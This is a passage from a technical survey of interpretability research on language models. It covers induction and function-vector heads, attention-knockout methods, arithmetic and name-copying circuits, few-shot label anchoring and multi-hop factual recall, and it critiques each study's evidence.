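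Leaving the top function-vector heads in place could also make induction look less important than it is. If a head helps with few-shot tasks because it does induction, it will get a high function-vector score, and the experiment will not remove it. The induction heads that are removed may therefore be the less useful ones. The result does show that a high induction score alone is a poor guide to a head's importance for few-shot learning in larger models, but it doesn't rule out that induction contributes in heads that score high on both measures.

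Yin and Steinhardt consider a related possibility, that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. They argue against it by pointing out that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts the model's performance a lot. This is good evidence that many of these heads don't need strong induction in the finished model, but it doesn't show how the heads developed.

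In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found no case of the reverse. They suggest that learning induction first might make function vectors easier to learn, and that suppressing induction during training would test this.

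### Training a model with little reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one, they ignored the loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the text. In the sentence about the cat, the second "cat" would not count, because "The cat" has already occurred. This removed nearly a third of tokens from the loss. They call the method HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

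The two models then had to do 34 tasks, such as naming capitals or translating words, based on five examples. Because some tasks have few possible answers, the right one can appear among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore also tested the models with examples that never contained the right answer.

| | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with an induction score above 80 percent, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
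| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Average accuracy when no example contains the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model was 66 percent less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences, but about as good on the 34 tasks. It did better than the ordinary model when the answer could not be copied from an example. Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and it depended on them.

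The reduced training signal doesn't explain the loss of copying. Şahin and colleagues trained a third model while ignoring the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences correctly 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for HAPAX.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that models need a large set of strong induction heads before they can develop function vectors. It doesn't rule out that weak induction helps, since HAPAX reduced induction without removing it. Six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest induction scores found the place to copy from but lowered the probability of the right token. The models' accuracies were also low, at only 4.3 and 6.1 percent on translation, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder tasks or much larger models.

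Copying does contribute to few-shot accuracy when the prompt contains the answer. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model scored 39.2 percent with the usual examples but 4.7 percent when none of them contained the right answer. Among tasks where the answer has to come from the prompt, HAPAX models also did worse on nearly all those with a statistically significant difference. A researcher who tests induction heads only on capitals may therefore miss that they matter on tasks like these.

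Şahin and colleagues also explain the 2022 measure, the token-loss difference. In the ordinary model it rose suddenly, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but in the HAPAX model it got worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues left out tokens that copying could predict, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly, so the early rise mostly reflects copying.

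### Later replications

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations on three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary transformer with three billion parameters and 36 layers. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by duplicating some of its layers during training. The third had fewer separate layers and ran one block of them twice.

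The main results held in all three models. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more, and removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, even though they left the top function-vector heads in place. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on how its layers were created, as well as on its size. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four layers.

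They also measured the damage at different positions in the text after removing 9 percent of heads. It soon levelled off when function-vector heads were removed, but kept growing along the text when induction heads were removed. This makes sense if induction heads help by finding repeated material, because a longer text contains more of it.

The category of function-vector heads may be too broad. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that some candidate heads support the right answer and others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of three Pythia models and two kinds of task. Removing both kinds of head together can therefore hide large effects.

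Induction can also take a more abstract form. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies Gemma 2-2B on sequences that follow a rule such as ABA or ABB, where the last item repeats the first or the second. Earlier work had found that symbolic induction heads, which apply such rules to arbitrary items, largely overlap with function-vector heads. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised Gemma's accuracy from 1 to 86 percent on ABA and from 11 to 89 percent on ABB.

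The function vector could also partly replace the symbolic induction heads. With seven of these heads set to zero, the model still scored 65 percent on ABA and 89 percent on ABB. Accuracy fell to 13 and 29 percent when nine other heads that turn the rule into an answer were set to zero instead. On these tasks, then, the function vector seems to provide much of what the symbolic induction heads normally do. Yin and Steinhardt's score might not detect symbolic induction heads, because it measures only whether a head matches identical tokens in a random sequence. Their ablations are evidence against literal copying as the main source of few-shot learning, but not against every mechanism that finds a pattern in the examples and continues it.

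## Blocking tokens from reading other tokens

Removing function-vector heads shows that a model needs them for few-shot tasks, but it doesn't show which earlier tokens supply the information they use. To find out, researchers can leave every component in place and block certain tokens from reading others. If the model still gives the right answer, it did not need that access.

### Attention knockout

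Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They blocked the last position from reading the subject tokens, here "Beats Music", in every head of several neighbouring layers at once. To do this, they set the last position's attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weights zero.

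The experiment used about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly. It blocked access across windows of nine layers in the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and five layers in the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking access to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking access to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

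A large drop means that direct reading in those layers matters. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the last position may get the same information another way. It may read the subject in a layer outside the window, which is why Geva and colleagues blocked several layers together. It may also get the information through another token. For example, even with the direct link blocked, "owned" could read "Music" in an early layer, and the last position could then read "owned".

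### Before or after the softmax

Knockout before the softmax also changes how much a position reads from the other tokens, because the softmax makes the attention weights sum to one. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and we block the first token. Setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax raises the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25, while setting its weight to zero after the softmax leaves them at 0.3 and 0.1.

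*WISH* (2026), which studies attention heads in vision-language models, derives the general rule. If $R$ is the set of blocked positions and $b$ is their total weight, blocking before the softmax changes every other weight to

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-b}.$$

For a single head, the two methods therefore produce outputs that point in the same direction but differ in length. If $o_i$ is the head's usual output and $v_j$ the transformed vector from position $j$, the outputs are

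$$\text{zeroing after: } o_i - \sum_{j \in R} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{blocking before: } \frac{1}{1-b}\Big(o_i - \sum_{j \in R} a_{ij} v_j\Big).$$

Blocking before the softmax makes the remainder 2.5 times as long when $b = 0.6$ and 100 times as long when $b = 0.99$. A head that normally reads almost only the blocked token may then write a lot of information that it usually barely passes on.

Zeroing after the softmax avoids this, but it doesn't remove access completely, because the blocked token's score still affects the other weights. If the blocked token had matched the query less well, the weights might have been 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Zeroing the first would then leave 0.6 and 0.2 instead of 0.3 and 0.1. The output vector would be twice as long, so its length could in principle give later components information about how well the blocked token matched. Blocking before the softmax gives 0.75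 and 0.25 in both cases, so it is the stricter test of access, but zeroing gives a cleaner measure of what the blocked token's value contributed.

*WISH* also confirms that attention weight is a poor guide to what a model uses. It estimates how much knocking out each head would matter and selects the heads with the largest estimates. In six models, blocking these heads from the whole image lowered the log-probability of words for objects by 0.21 to 1.75, compared with at most 0.04 for random heads. Blocking the heads that attended most to the image had, on average, no more than 37 percent of the effect of blocking the selected heads. The comparison favours the selected heads, since *WISH* chose them by estimating nearly the same effect, but the gap is large.

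### Mental arithmetic at the last token

A model that answers "42 + 20 + 15 =" in one step, without writing anything down, could first add 42 and 20 at the position of "20" and bring in the 15 later. That position has access to both numbers, so the explanation passes the access check. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested whether the model needs any such step by restricting Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, in three stages:

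1. In the first 15 layers, no position gets information about the particular numbers at other positions.
2. In the next two layers, the last position can read all the others, which can read only themselves.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last position can read only itself.

For the waiting stage they developed *context-aware mean ablation*. It replaces the vector at each position with an average over other prompts that have the same token there. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_i^{L}(t')$ is the vector at that position after $L$ layers on the prompt $t'$, the replacement is

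$$\tilde{x}_i^{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t' \sim P(t' \,\mid\, t'_i = t_i)}\big[x_i^{L}(t')\big].$$

For the "20" in the example, this means running many prompts of the form A + 20 + C with different values of A and averaging the vectors at "20". The value of C doesn't matter because the causal mask prevents "20" from reading later tokens. The average still reflects that 20 is the second number in a sum, but contains no information about the 42.

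For the other two stages they used *attention-based peeking*, which gives each position a list of positions it may read and sets the attention scores for all other positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The first token always stays on the list because it is the model's attention sink, and the model performs terribly without it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly lets a token read only itself and the first token, which is also included to keep the model in a reasonable working range.

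Mamidanna and colleagues define faithfulness as the restricted model's accuracy on the prompts that the full model gets right. It was 0.995 for A + B + C. In the restricted model, no position before the last has information about more than one of the numbers, so all the adding, including A + B, must happen at the last position, from layer 15 onwards.

Faithfulness collapses if the tokens wait for 16 layers instead of 15, or if the transfer stops after one layer. Very few heads transfer the numbers. Removing 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 still left an accuracy of 95.5 percent. Of the five that remained, two in layer 15 attend mainly to B and C, and one in layer 16 attends mainly to A, which would explain why the transfer takes two layers.

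Mamidanna and colleagues also tried four simpler ways of delaying the exchange of information between tokens: copying the original embeddings to layer 15, running each token through the early layers on its own, averaging over prompts of random tokens, and letting each token read only itself and the first token. All four gave zero faithfulness. The tokens probably need general information from their surroundings, such as that they belong to a sum, and the context-aware average preserves it. A failure after blocking attention shows that the blocked tokens supplied something necessary, but doesn't identify what. A researcher who had only blocked attention might therefore have concluded that information about the specific numbers must pass between tokens in the first 15 layers.

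### Where the restricted model does badly

The layers that work for A + B + C don't work for all arithmetic. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J needed shorter waiting stages and seven or eight layers of transfer, and still did much worse.

| Model and prompt | Full model's accuracy | Restricted model's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Llama-3-8B, A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 |
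| Llama-3-8B, A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 |
| Llama-3-8B, A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 |
| Llama-3-8B, A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 |
| Llama-3-8B, A + B asked in words | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B, A + B as a story about cookies | 0.998 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B, A + B in a line of Python | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-6.9B, A + B | 0.584 | 0.620 |
| GPT-J, A + B | 0.559 | 0.647 |

The full model rarely solves A − B + C problems and perhaps has no consistent method for them, which may explain the poor result. Llama-3.1-8B gets 97.7 percent of them right, and its faithfulness under the same restrictions is 0.967.

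This doesn't explain the failures on the story and the Python code, which the full model handles almost perfectly. However, Mamidanna and colleagues reused the layers they had found for A + B + C, so these failures don't show that the model combines the numbers at an earlier token. The last position might need to read the numbers in other layers, or get other information from the words in between. The method also requires each number to be a single token, which excludes models such as Qwen and Gemma that split numbers into digits.

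### Does the intact model add A and B earlier?

Mamidanna and colleagues showed directly that Llama doesn't need to work out partial sums at earlier positions to solve A + B + C. They take this result to suggest that it doesn't do so, but the intact model might still compute A + B at the second number and use it, adding all three numbers at the end only when the restrictions prevent this.

Some of their evidence does come from the intact model. Blocking the last position from reading other tokens in layer 15 alone caused a large drop on every task, and doing the same in layer 16 caused one on all but two. The same five heads in these layers were also the most important for A + B + C. If the last position read only a finished A + B from the second number, it wouldn't need a head that attends to A. The last position therefore likely reads the three numbers separately, though a partial sum could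 also contribute.

Finding the partial result inside the model wouldn't show that the answer depends on it. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, applied the unembedding to the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B after each layer. On prompts such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", the intermediate result, here 9, was the top-ranked token in at least one layer for 63.6 percent of the 4,401 problems the model solved. It appeared between layers 16 and 27.

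Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a case where an intermediate result was present at an earlier token and the model did not read it from there. They trained small ten-layer transformers to convert numbers to other bases. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the model has to output

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B .$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 0$, the answer is 15. The models were right 99.8 percent of the time on combinations of number and base they had not seen in training. The token for $D$ comes after those for $N$ and $B$, so its position has access to everything needed to compute the quotient $N/B^D$, and a probe there recovered the quotient with $R^2 = 0.96$. Probes on untrained networks also did well, so the probe's success might not show that the trained models compute the quotient.

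Darade and Thorat then blocked the two output positions from reading the position of $D$. Accuracy fell to 32 percent, so the model uses this link. To find out what the link carries, they left it open but replaced its keys and values with those from another prompt. No answers changed when the other prompt had a different $N$ or a different $B$, but when it had a different $D$, 99.8 percent changed to the answers for the other prompt. The quotient depends on all three inputs, so the output positions can't be using a quotient from the position of $D$. They read only $D$ there and get $N$ and $B$ elsewhere.

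The same experiment would help with Llama. The prompt would still be A + B + C, but the keys and values at the second number would come from a prompt with a different A. If the answer changed, the last position would be using information about A from that position, though not necessarily a finished sum.

### Copying a name

Copying a name from a prompt looks like an even simpler task for the last position, which can read the name directly. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, using Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They put each of 100 names into five prompt templates. Half the names were one token long, such as "Einstein", and half were two tokens, such as "Emily Dickinson". One template describes the person as a friend and includes a question about the friend's name. The others put the name on a badge, in a visitors' register, in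 a plain statement, or in a list with an apple, a mouse and a flute.

He and colleagues counted an answer as exact if it contained the name as written, and as non-exact if it referred to the right person in another way, such as "Albert" for "Einstein".

Their method for finding the layers that do the copying, *genie-in-a-bottle*, lets the last position read the name only within a chosen window of layers. It takes three runs:

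1. Run the prompt with the name up to the start of the window and save the vector at the name's position.
2. Insert this vector into a prompt that has an unrelated token in place of the name, run the window, and save the vector at the last position.
3. Insert that vector into a fresh run of the prompt without the name, at the end of the window, and let the model finish.

The surrounding tokens can't read the name in any of these runs. He and colleagues used only one-token names here and left out cases where this block alone caused a wrong name or garbled text.

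Windows in the first half of the model never produced the right person. In the second half, windows of eight layers worked best around layer 20, did badly around layer 24 and improved somewhat towards the end. Windows of 12 layers succeeded almost every time near the end. These results count exact and non-exact answers together.

The opposite test, *attention lobotomy*, sets chosen attention weights to zero after the softmax. Blocking all reading of the name in windows of eight layers caused few or no failures in the first half of the model but many in the second half, again with two peaks and a dip near layer 24. The two tests agree well, which is fairly convincing evidence that two groups of late layers do most of the copying on these prompts.

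The early layers seem to help in some other way. When He and colleagues let the layers outside a ten-layer window read the unrelated token in the name's place, success generally rose, even though that token competes with the name. They conclude that early attention to this position prepares for the later copying. Alternatively, zeroing so many weights may put the model in an unusual state, and reading almost any token there may bring it closer to normal.

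### Do the surrounding tokens store the name?

Direct access to the name was not enough for the model to copy it reliably. He and colleagues used attention lobotomy to stop the surrounding tokens from reading the name, while the last position could still read both the name and those tokens. Almost half the time, the model then gave a non-exact answer that identified the person without copying the word, such as "George" for "Orwell".

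In the friend and list templates, the model often failed to name the right person. When asked for the person in a list that included "Nobel", it answered "Mouse". In both templates, the last position's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers. Restoring its attention weights to their earlier values brought back the right person in almost every case. So the surrounding tokens affect where the last position reads, as in Q-composition. Letting these tokens read the name in only two layers greatly improved exact copying, and layers 5 and 6 worked best.

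He and colleagues tested the natural explanation, that the surrounding tokens store the name and the last position copies it from them, by reversing the restriction. The surrounding tokens could read the name, but the last position could read only the surrounding tokens. Nearly all the answers were wrong names or not names at all.

This shows that those tokens don't hold a usable copy of the name in most prompts. They might still hold part of what exact copying requires, such as information about the spelling that helps only in combination with the name itself. The test wouldn't detect that, because it removes the name's direct contribution.

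In one exception, the number of right answers rose substantially when a short description such as "a physicist" followed "Einstein", though most answers were still wrong. A false description didn't help, and "a human" helped very little. He and colleagues conclude that a true description closely associated with the person can store the name.

They argue that the model could not have guessed the name, because "a physicist" also fits Newton. But the names are very famous, and a model that has to name some physicist may well output "Einstein". Guessing would also explain why false descriptions and "a human" don't help. Running the same prompts with an unrelated token in place of the name would show how often the model guesses right from the description alone.

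### Whether examples in a prompt inform one another

Few-shot prompts may be a better case of tokens storing information from their surroundings. According to *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), each label in a prompt of classified texts, such as "Positive" after a film review, gathers information from its example in the model's early layers. In the later layers, the last position reads this information from the labels to classify a new text.

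Wang and colleagues tested the first half of this account in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by setting the labels' attention to all earlier words to zero. This changed the models' answers a lot when done in the first five layers, but very little when done in the last five. Doing the same to random other words also had little effect, so the large effect was specific to the labels. Because the blocked labels lost access to earlier examples as well as their own, the result fits both the account in which each label summarises one example and one in which the examples inform one another.

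In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these possibilities in Gemma-2 2B. Their circuits consist of links between positions, such as from one example's answer to the next example's answer, and each link covers all heads and layers.

Circuits that ignore position can hide such differences. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that a connection may seem to have no effect when a large positive effect at one position cancels a large negative effect at another. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, such cancellation changed 17 percent of the top-ranked connections, while using a different data sample changed 4 percent.

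Bakalova and colleagues cut a link by giving the reading position keys and values from a prompt with random words in place of the examples, rather than by blocking attention. All other positions read the original keys and values. The reading position still receives the information that the prompt consists of pairs with separators, but not which words they contain.

The circuit suggested by the 2023 account links each input to its own answer, and links the answers and the new input to the last position. This table gives the circuit's accuracy with ten examples, before and after adding links between examples.

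| Task | Full model | Separate examples | With links between examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Present to past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Person to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalise a word | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The older account is therefore nearly sufficient for some tasks and clearly insufficient for others. Larger models show a similar pattern on capitalisation. In Gemma-2 9B, the circuit with separate examples scored 0.16 on that task, and adding links between the answers raised the score to 0.97.

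Bakalova and colleagues also tested what the links carry by replacing the keys and values on one kind of link with those from carefully chosen prompts. For countries and capitals, replacing the links between answers with those from entirely different examples did little harm if the answers were still capitals, but it did hurt if they were not. These links seem to carry information to later examples about the type of answer to expect, rather than the particular words that came before.

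The last position also doesn't seem to look for the examples most similar to the new input, as an induction head would. Replacing the queries or keys on its links to the answers with those from other prompts for the same task had almost no effect on accuracy. This fits the finding that literal induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy in larger models.

Links between examples matter more when the examples are ambiguous. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same form in the present and the past, so a pair like "put, put" could also be an example of copying. When seven of the ten pairs were ambiguous in this way, the full model still gave the right past tense 95 percent of the time, but the accuracy of the circuit that kept the examples separate fell to 56 percent. Adding a larger set of links, including some through the separators, brought the circuit's accuracy back up to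 90 percent.

Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the ambiguous pairs need information about the task from the clear ones. They replaced what the last position reads from the ambiguous pairs with values from a prompt in which every pair was ambiguous. Accuracy stayed at 90 percent, so the ambiguous pairs don't need that information. But when they replaced what the last position reads from the clear pairs with values from a prompt in which every pair was clear, accuracy fell to 46 percent. The clear pairs apparently have to change in response to the ambiguous ones to outweigh them.

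More than one set of links can be sufficient. For countries and capitals, adding links from each country to later countries raised the accuracy of the circuit with separate examples from 0.41 to 0.81, while adding links from each capital to later countries instead raised it to 0.82. Bakalova and colleagues chose the links between countries because they leave fewer routes to interpret. This is a reasonable preference, but it isn't evidence that the intact model relies on those links more than on the links from capitals.

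## Layer order and multi-step recall

A layer can't read what later layers write, so the access check applies to depth as well as position. Suppose an MLP in layer 10 stores the fact that John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. If no position holds both "John Lennon" and "spouse" until layer 20, the MLP has already run by then and can't supply the fact.

This could matter for a prompt like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to find the performer, John Lennon, before it can look up his spouse. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity because he connects the two facts. According to the timing argument, a model can store both facts and still fail because it finds the bridge entity only after the layers that hold the second fact have run.

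Failures of this kind are common. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested Llama 3 3B on 18 kinds of two-step task in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* Even when the model got each step right separately, it got the combined question wrong in 20 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the task. Serval (2026) found a similar gap in weekday arithmetic in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, where SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, got 96 percent of one-step questions right but only 36 percent of two-step ones.

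### Finding the bridge entity

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested the timing argument on six LLaMA and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-step queries and removed those a model could answer from a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared queries the model got right with queries it got wrong despite answering each step correctly on its own.

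They used Patchscopes to locate the bridge. This method copies a vector into another prompt, which contains short descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder. If the model replaces the placeholder with a description of John Lennon, the vector contained enough information to identify him.

This worked in 41 to 78 percent of cases at the last token of "Imagine". The table shows the average layer at which each answer first became readable in LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

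| What Patchscopes recovered | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Bridge, at the last token | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Final answer, at the last token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

Biran and colleagues conclude that the early layers find the bridge, the middle layers move information about it to the last token, and the later layers find the final answer there. The table fits this order, but the evidence from the other models is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later in failed queries than in successful ones, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

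Another problem is that in three models, including this one, the final answer became readable at the last token at an earlier layer, on average, than the bridge did. These averages cover different sets of queries, so they don't prove that the order was reversed in any single query. But the model may not need the bridge at the last token. Both "spouse" and "performer" come before "Imagine", so the position of "Imagine" has access to the whole question. The model could find "Yoko Ono" there and move only the answer to the end.

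### Running a later state through earlier layers

If the bridge arrives too late, feeding it back into an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They ran a failed query, saved the vector at one position in a later layer, and ran the query again with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. Patching at "Imagine" repaired 32 to 66 percent of failures, and patching at the last token repaired 36 to 62 percent.

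These figures count a query as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has about 500 such pairs. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39 percent of failures would count as repaired. Real attempts aren't independent, and the successful ones cluster in certain layers, so accident is unlikely to explain all the repairs. But the figures don't measure how many failures a pair of layers chosen in advance would repair.

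The clusters give mixed support to the timing argument. At the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, vectors from upper layers often helped when inserted into lower ones, as the argument predicts. At "Imagine", the vectors that helped came mostly from lower layers, where the model was still finding the bridge, so those repairs may have helped with the first fact rather than the second.

A repair could also work because the inserted vector disrupts a wrong answer, whatever information the vector contains. In that case, the repair's success would not show that the bridge had arrived too late.

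### Why composition failed and comparison succeeded

Researchers who train a model from scratch can control which facts it sees and in what form. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data included every fact by itself, but the two-step questions in it were built from only 95 percent of the facts.

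The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, it had answered at most 9.2 percent of new two-step questions correctly, even when they used the same 95 percent of facts as the training questions. After about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Its accuracy on questions that combined two of the remaining facts was still zero after two million steps.

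Wang and colleagues used patching to find out how the trained model answered. Each question consisted of an entity, a first relation and a second relation, in that order. By layer 5, the position of the first relation held the bridge. Later layers combined the bridge with the second relation at the last position. Unlike in the prompt about "Imagine", this step could not happen at an earlier position, because the second relation comes last and the causal mask prevents earlier positions from accessing it.

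The later layers therefore need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. Training favors storing this copy only for facts that occur as the second step of a training question. For other facts, the model still found the bridge by layer 5, but the later layers apparently lacked the fact needed for the second step.

Comparing two entities, for example by age, also takes two facts, but neither look-up depends on the other. The model found both values in the lower layers and compared them in the upper ones. One copy of each fact was enough, and the model succeeded even with facts it had never seen in a comparison.

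In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the composition experiment with questions that mixed the two kinds of fact. The model eventually answered correctly when the first fact had never occurred in a two-step question, but always failed when the second fact had never occurred in one. The researchers then trained only layer 5 and above on the missing single facts, using internal vectors as input and no two-step questions. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had failed.

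They believe that the upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into an output, not to look anything up. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to facts missing from those layers. The extra training can't distinguish between these explanations, because it both supplies the facts and teaches the layers to look them up. The model used the same layers on the questions it answered correctly, so under either explanation, the failures were not caused by the bridge arriving unusually late.

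### Sharing weights between layers

If the second fact is missing from the later layers, letting them reuse the earlier layers' weights should help. Wang and colleagues gave the first four and last four layers the same weights, and the model began to answer questions that combined facts it had only seen separately. It learned to answer these more slowly than the other two-step questions.

Zhang and colleagues found the same in four tests of GPT-style and Llama-style models on invented facts and facts from Wikidata. Accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.97 when only the second fact was new to two-step questions, and between 0.54 and 0.84 when both facts were new to them.

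Sharing weights also changed how the model represented the bridge. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge's vector at layer 5 with the same entity's vector after layer 1 when it appears in the text. The cosine similarity was −0.003 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the model with shared weights. The early layers of an ordinary model may therefore be unable to use a bridge from a later layer, so back-patching could fail even if timing were the only problem.

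Shared weights don't guarantee success, though. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a model that ran the same layers twice on a similar task, and its accuracy on new two-step questions remained far from perfect. They also don't guarantee that the model does the same thing each time. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), a model learned to follow eight links in a graph by running the same two layers eight times. It mostly advanced one link per run on some walks and two links per run on others.

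Repeating layers seems to make stored facts more usable without increasing their number. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites experiments in which models with and without repeated layers stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. The repeated layers preserved or improved the models' ability to combine facts.

### Chains of more than two steps

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on questions with up to four steps, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" For two steps, 20,000 training questions were enough, but three steps took ten times as many and four steps a hundred times as many.

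Most of this growth came from the number of possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the original 20,000 questions were enough for four steps. Teaching the model shorter chains first also reduced the number of questions needed for four steps, from a hundred times the original number to five times.

They then tested whether the model used each intermediate answer by replacing the vector at the last position with one from a question in which a single intermediate entity was different. Changing the first entity mattered mainly in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the later ones in deeper layers. This is strong evidence that the model works through the chain in order. Llama did not show this pattern when adding three numbers. The result also suggests that longer chains need more layers. Yao and colleagues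 prove this in the worst case if attention doesn't depend on the starting entity, but their bound is far too weak to restrict four-step chains.

Similar chains occur when the facts are in the prompt. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer model on short programs with lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and asked it for the value of z. They then ran the program with a different number and patched vectors from that run into the original run. Attention heads in successive layers usually moved the number along the chain from one variable to the next.

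When the number was on the first line, however, the model often copied it straight to the end in layer 1. It had learned this shortcut early in training, when it simply guessed the first number in the program. The finished model was more than 99.9 percent accurate and still used the shortcut where it worked. An experiment on only those programs would have missed the stepwise mechanism.

Large pretrained models fit the stepwise account less well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of two to four steps. On two-step questions, the bridge became readable before the final answer. On four-step questions in Llama, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge was readable at the subject only from layer 5.6.

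Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls likely answers from the wording of the question before it works through the chain. For example, a question that asks for a continent has few possible answers, whatever the steps in between. To see whether this early recall affects the answer, they removed information about the subject from the last few tokens in early layers. The removal had a strong effect in GPT-J, especially on longer chains, but a much weaker one in Llama. So in Llama, the early answer may be readable but have little effect on the final answer.

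### Readable answers that the model doesn't use

In the grokking experiment, the bridge was readable at layer 5 throughout the long period in which the model improved on new questions. At the start of that period, replacing the vector that held it rarely changed the prediction. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had memorised the answer to each training question directly. By the end, the same replacement had a large effect. A researcher who only read the vectors would have found the bridge both times and might have concluded that the model always used it.

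A model can also succeed without a readable bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick could read the English opposite in Llama 3 3B's middle layers when the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, but they found almost no sign of the director when it gave the birth year of a film's director. Across tasks, a readable bridge was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$). The bridge was harder to find in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gave a result close to the answer's embedding, which suggests that the model has a direct route for those tasks.

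Swapping in another song's vector isn't enough to test whether a model uses the bridge. If the new song has a different performer, the answer may change because the model looks up the performer's spouse or because it has memorised an answer for that song. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the same bridge from a single fact that had never been part of a two-step question. The model had no memorised two-step answer for that fact, so it could get the right answer only from the bridge, and late in training it often did. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) also moves vectors between questions to locate the bridge, and treats reading the bridge from a vector as a separate matter.

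### Separating timing from other explanations

Each of the main alternatives to the timing argument makes a different prediction.

| Alternative | Experiment that separates it from timing |
|---|---|
| The model memorised an answer to the whole question | Insert a different bridge from a fact never used in a two-step question. A memorised answer should stay the same, while a looked-up one should change. |
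| Later layers have a second copy of the fact | Supply the bridge only after the layers that normally recall the fact. With a second copy, the model should still answer correctly. |
| The model guesses from the wording | Keep the wording and change only the bridge. A guess should stay the same. |
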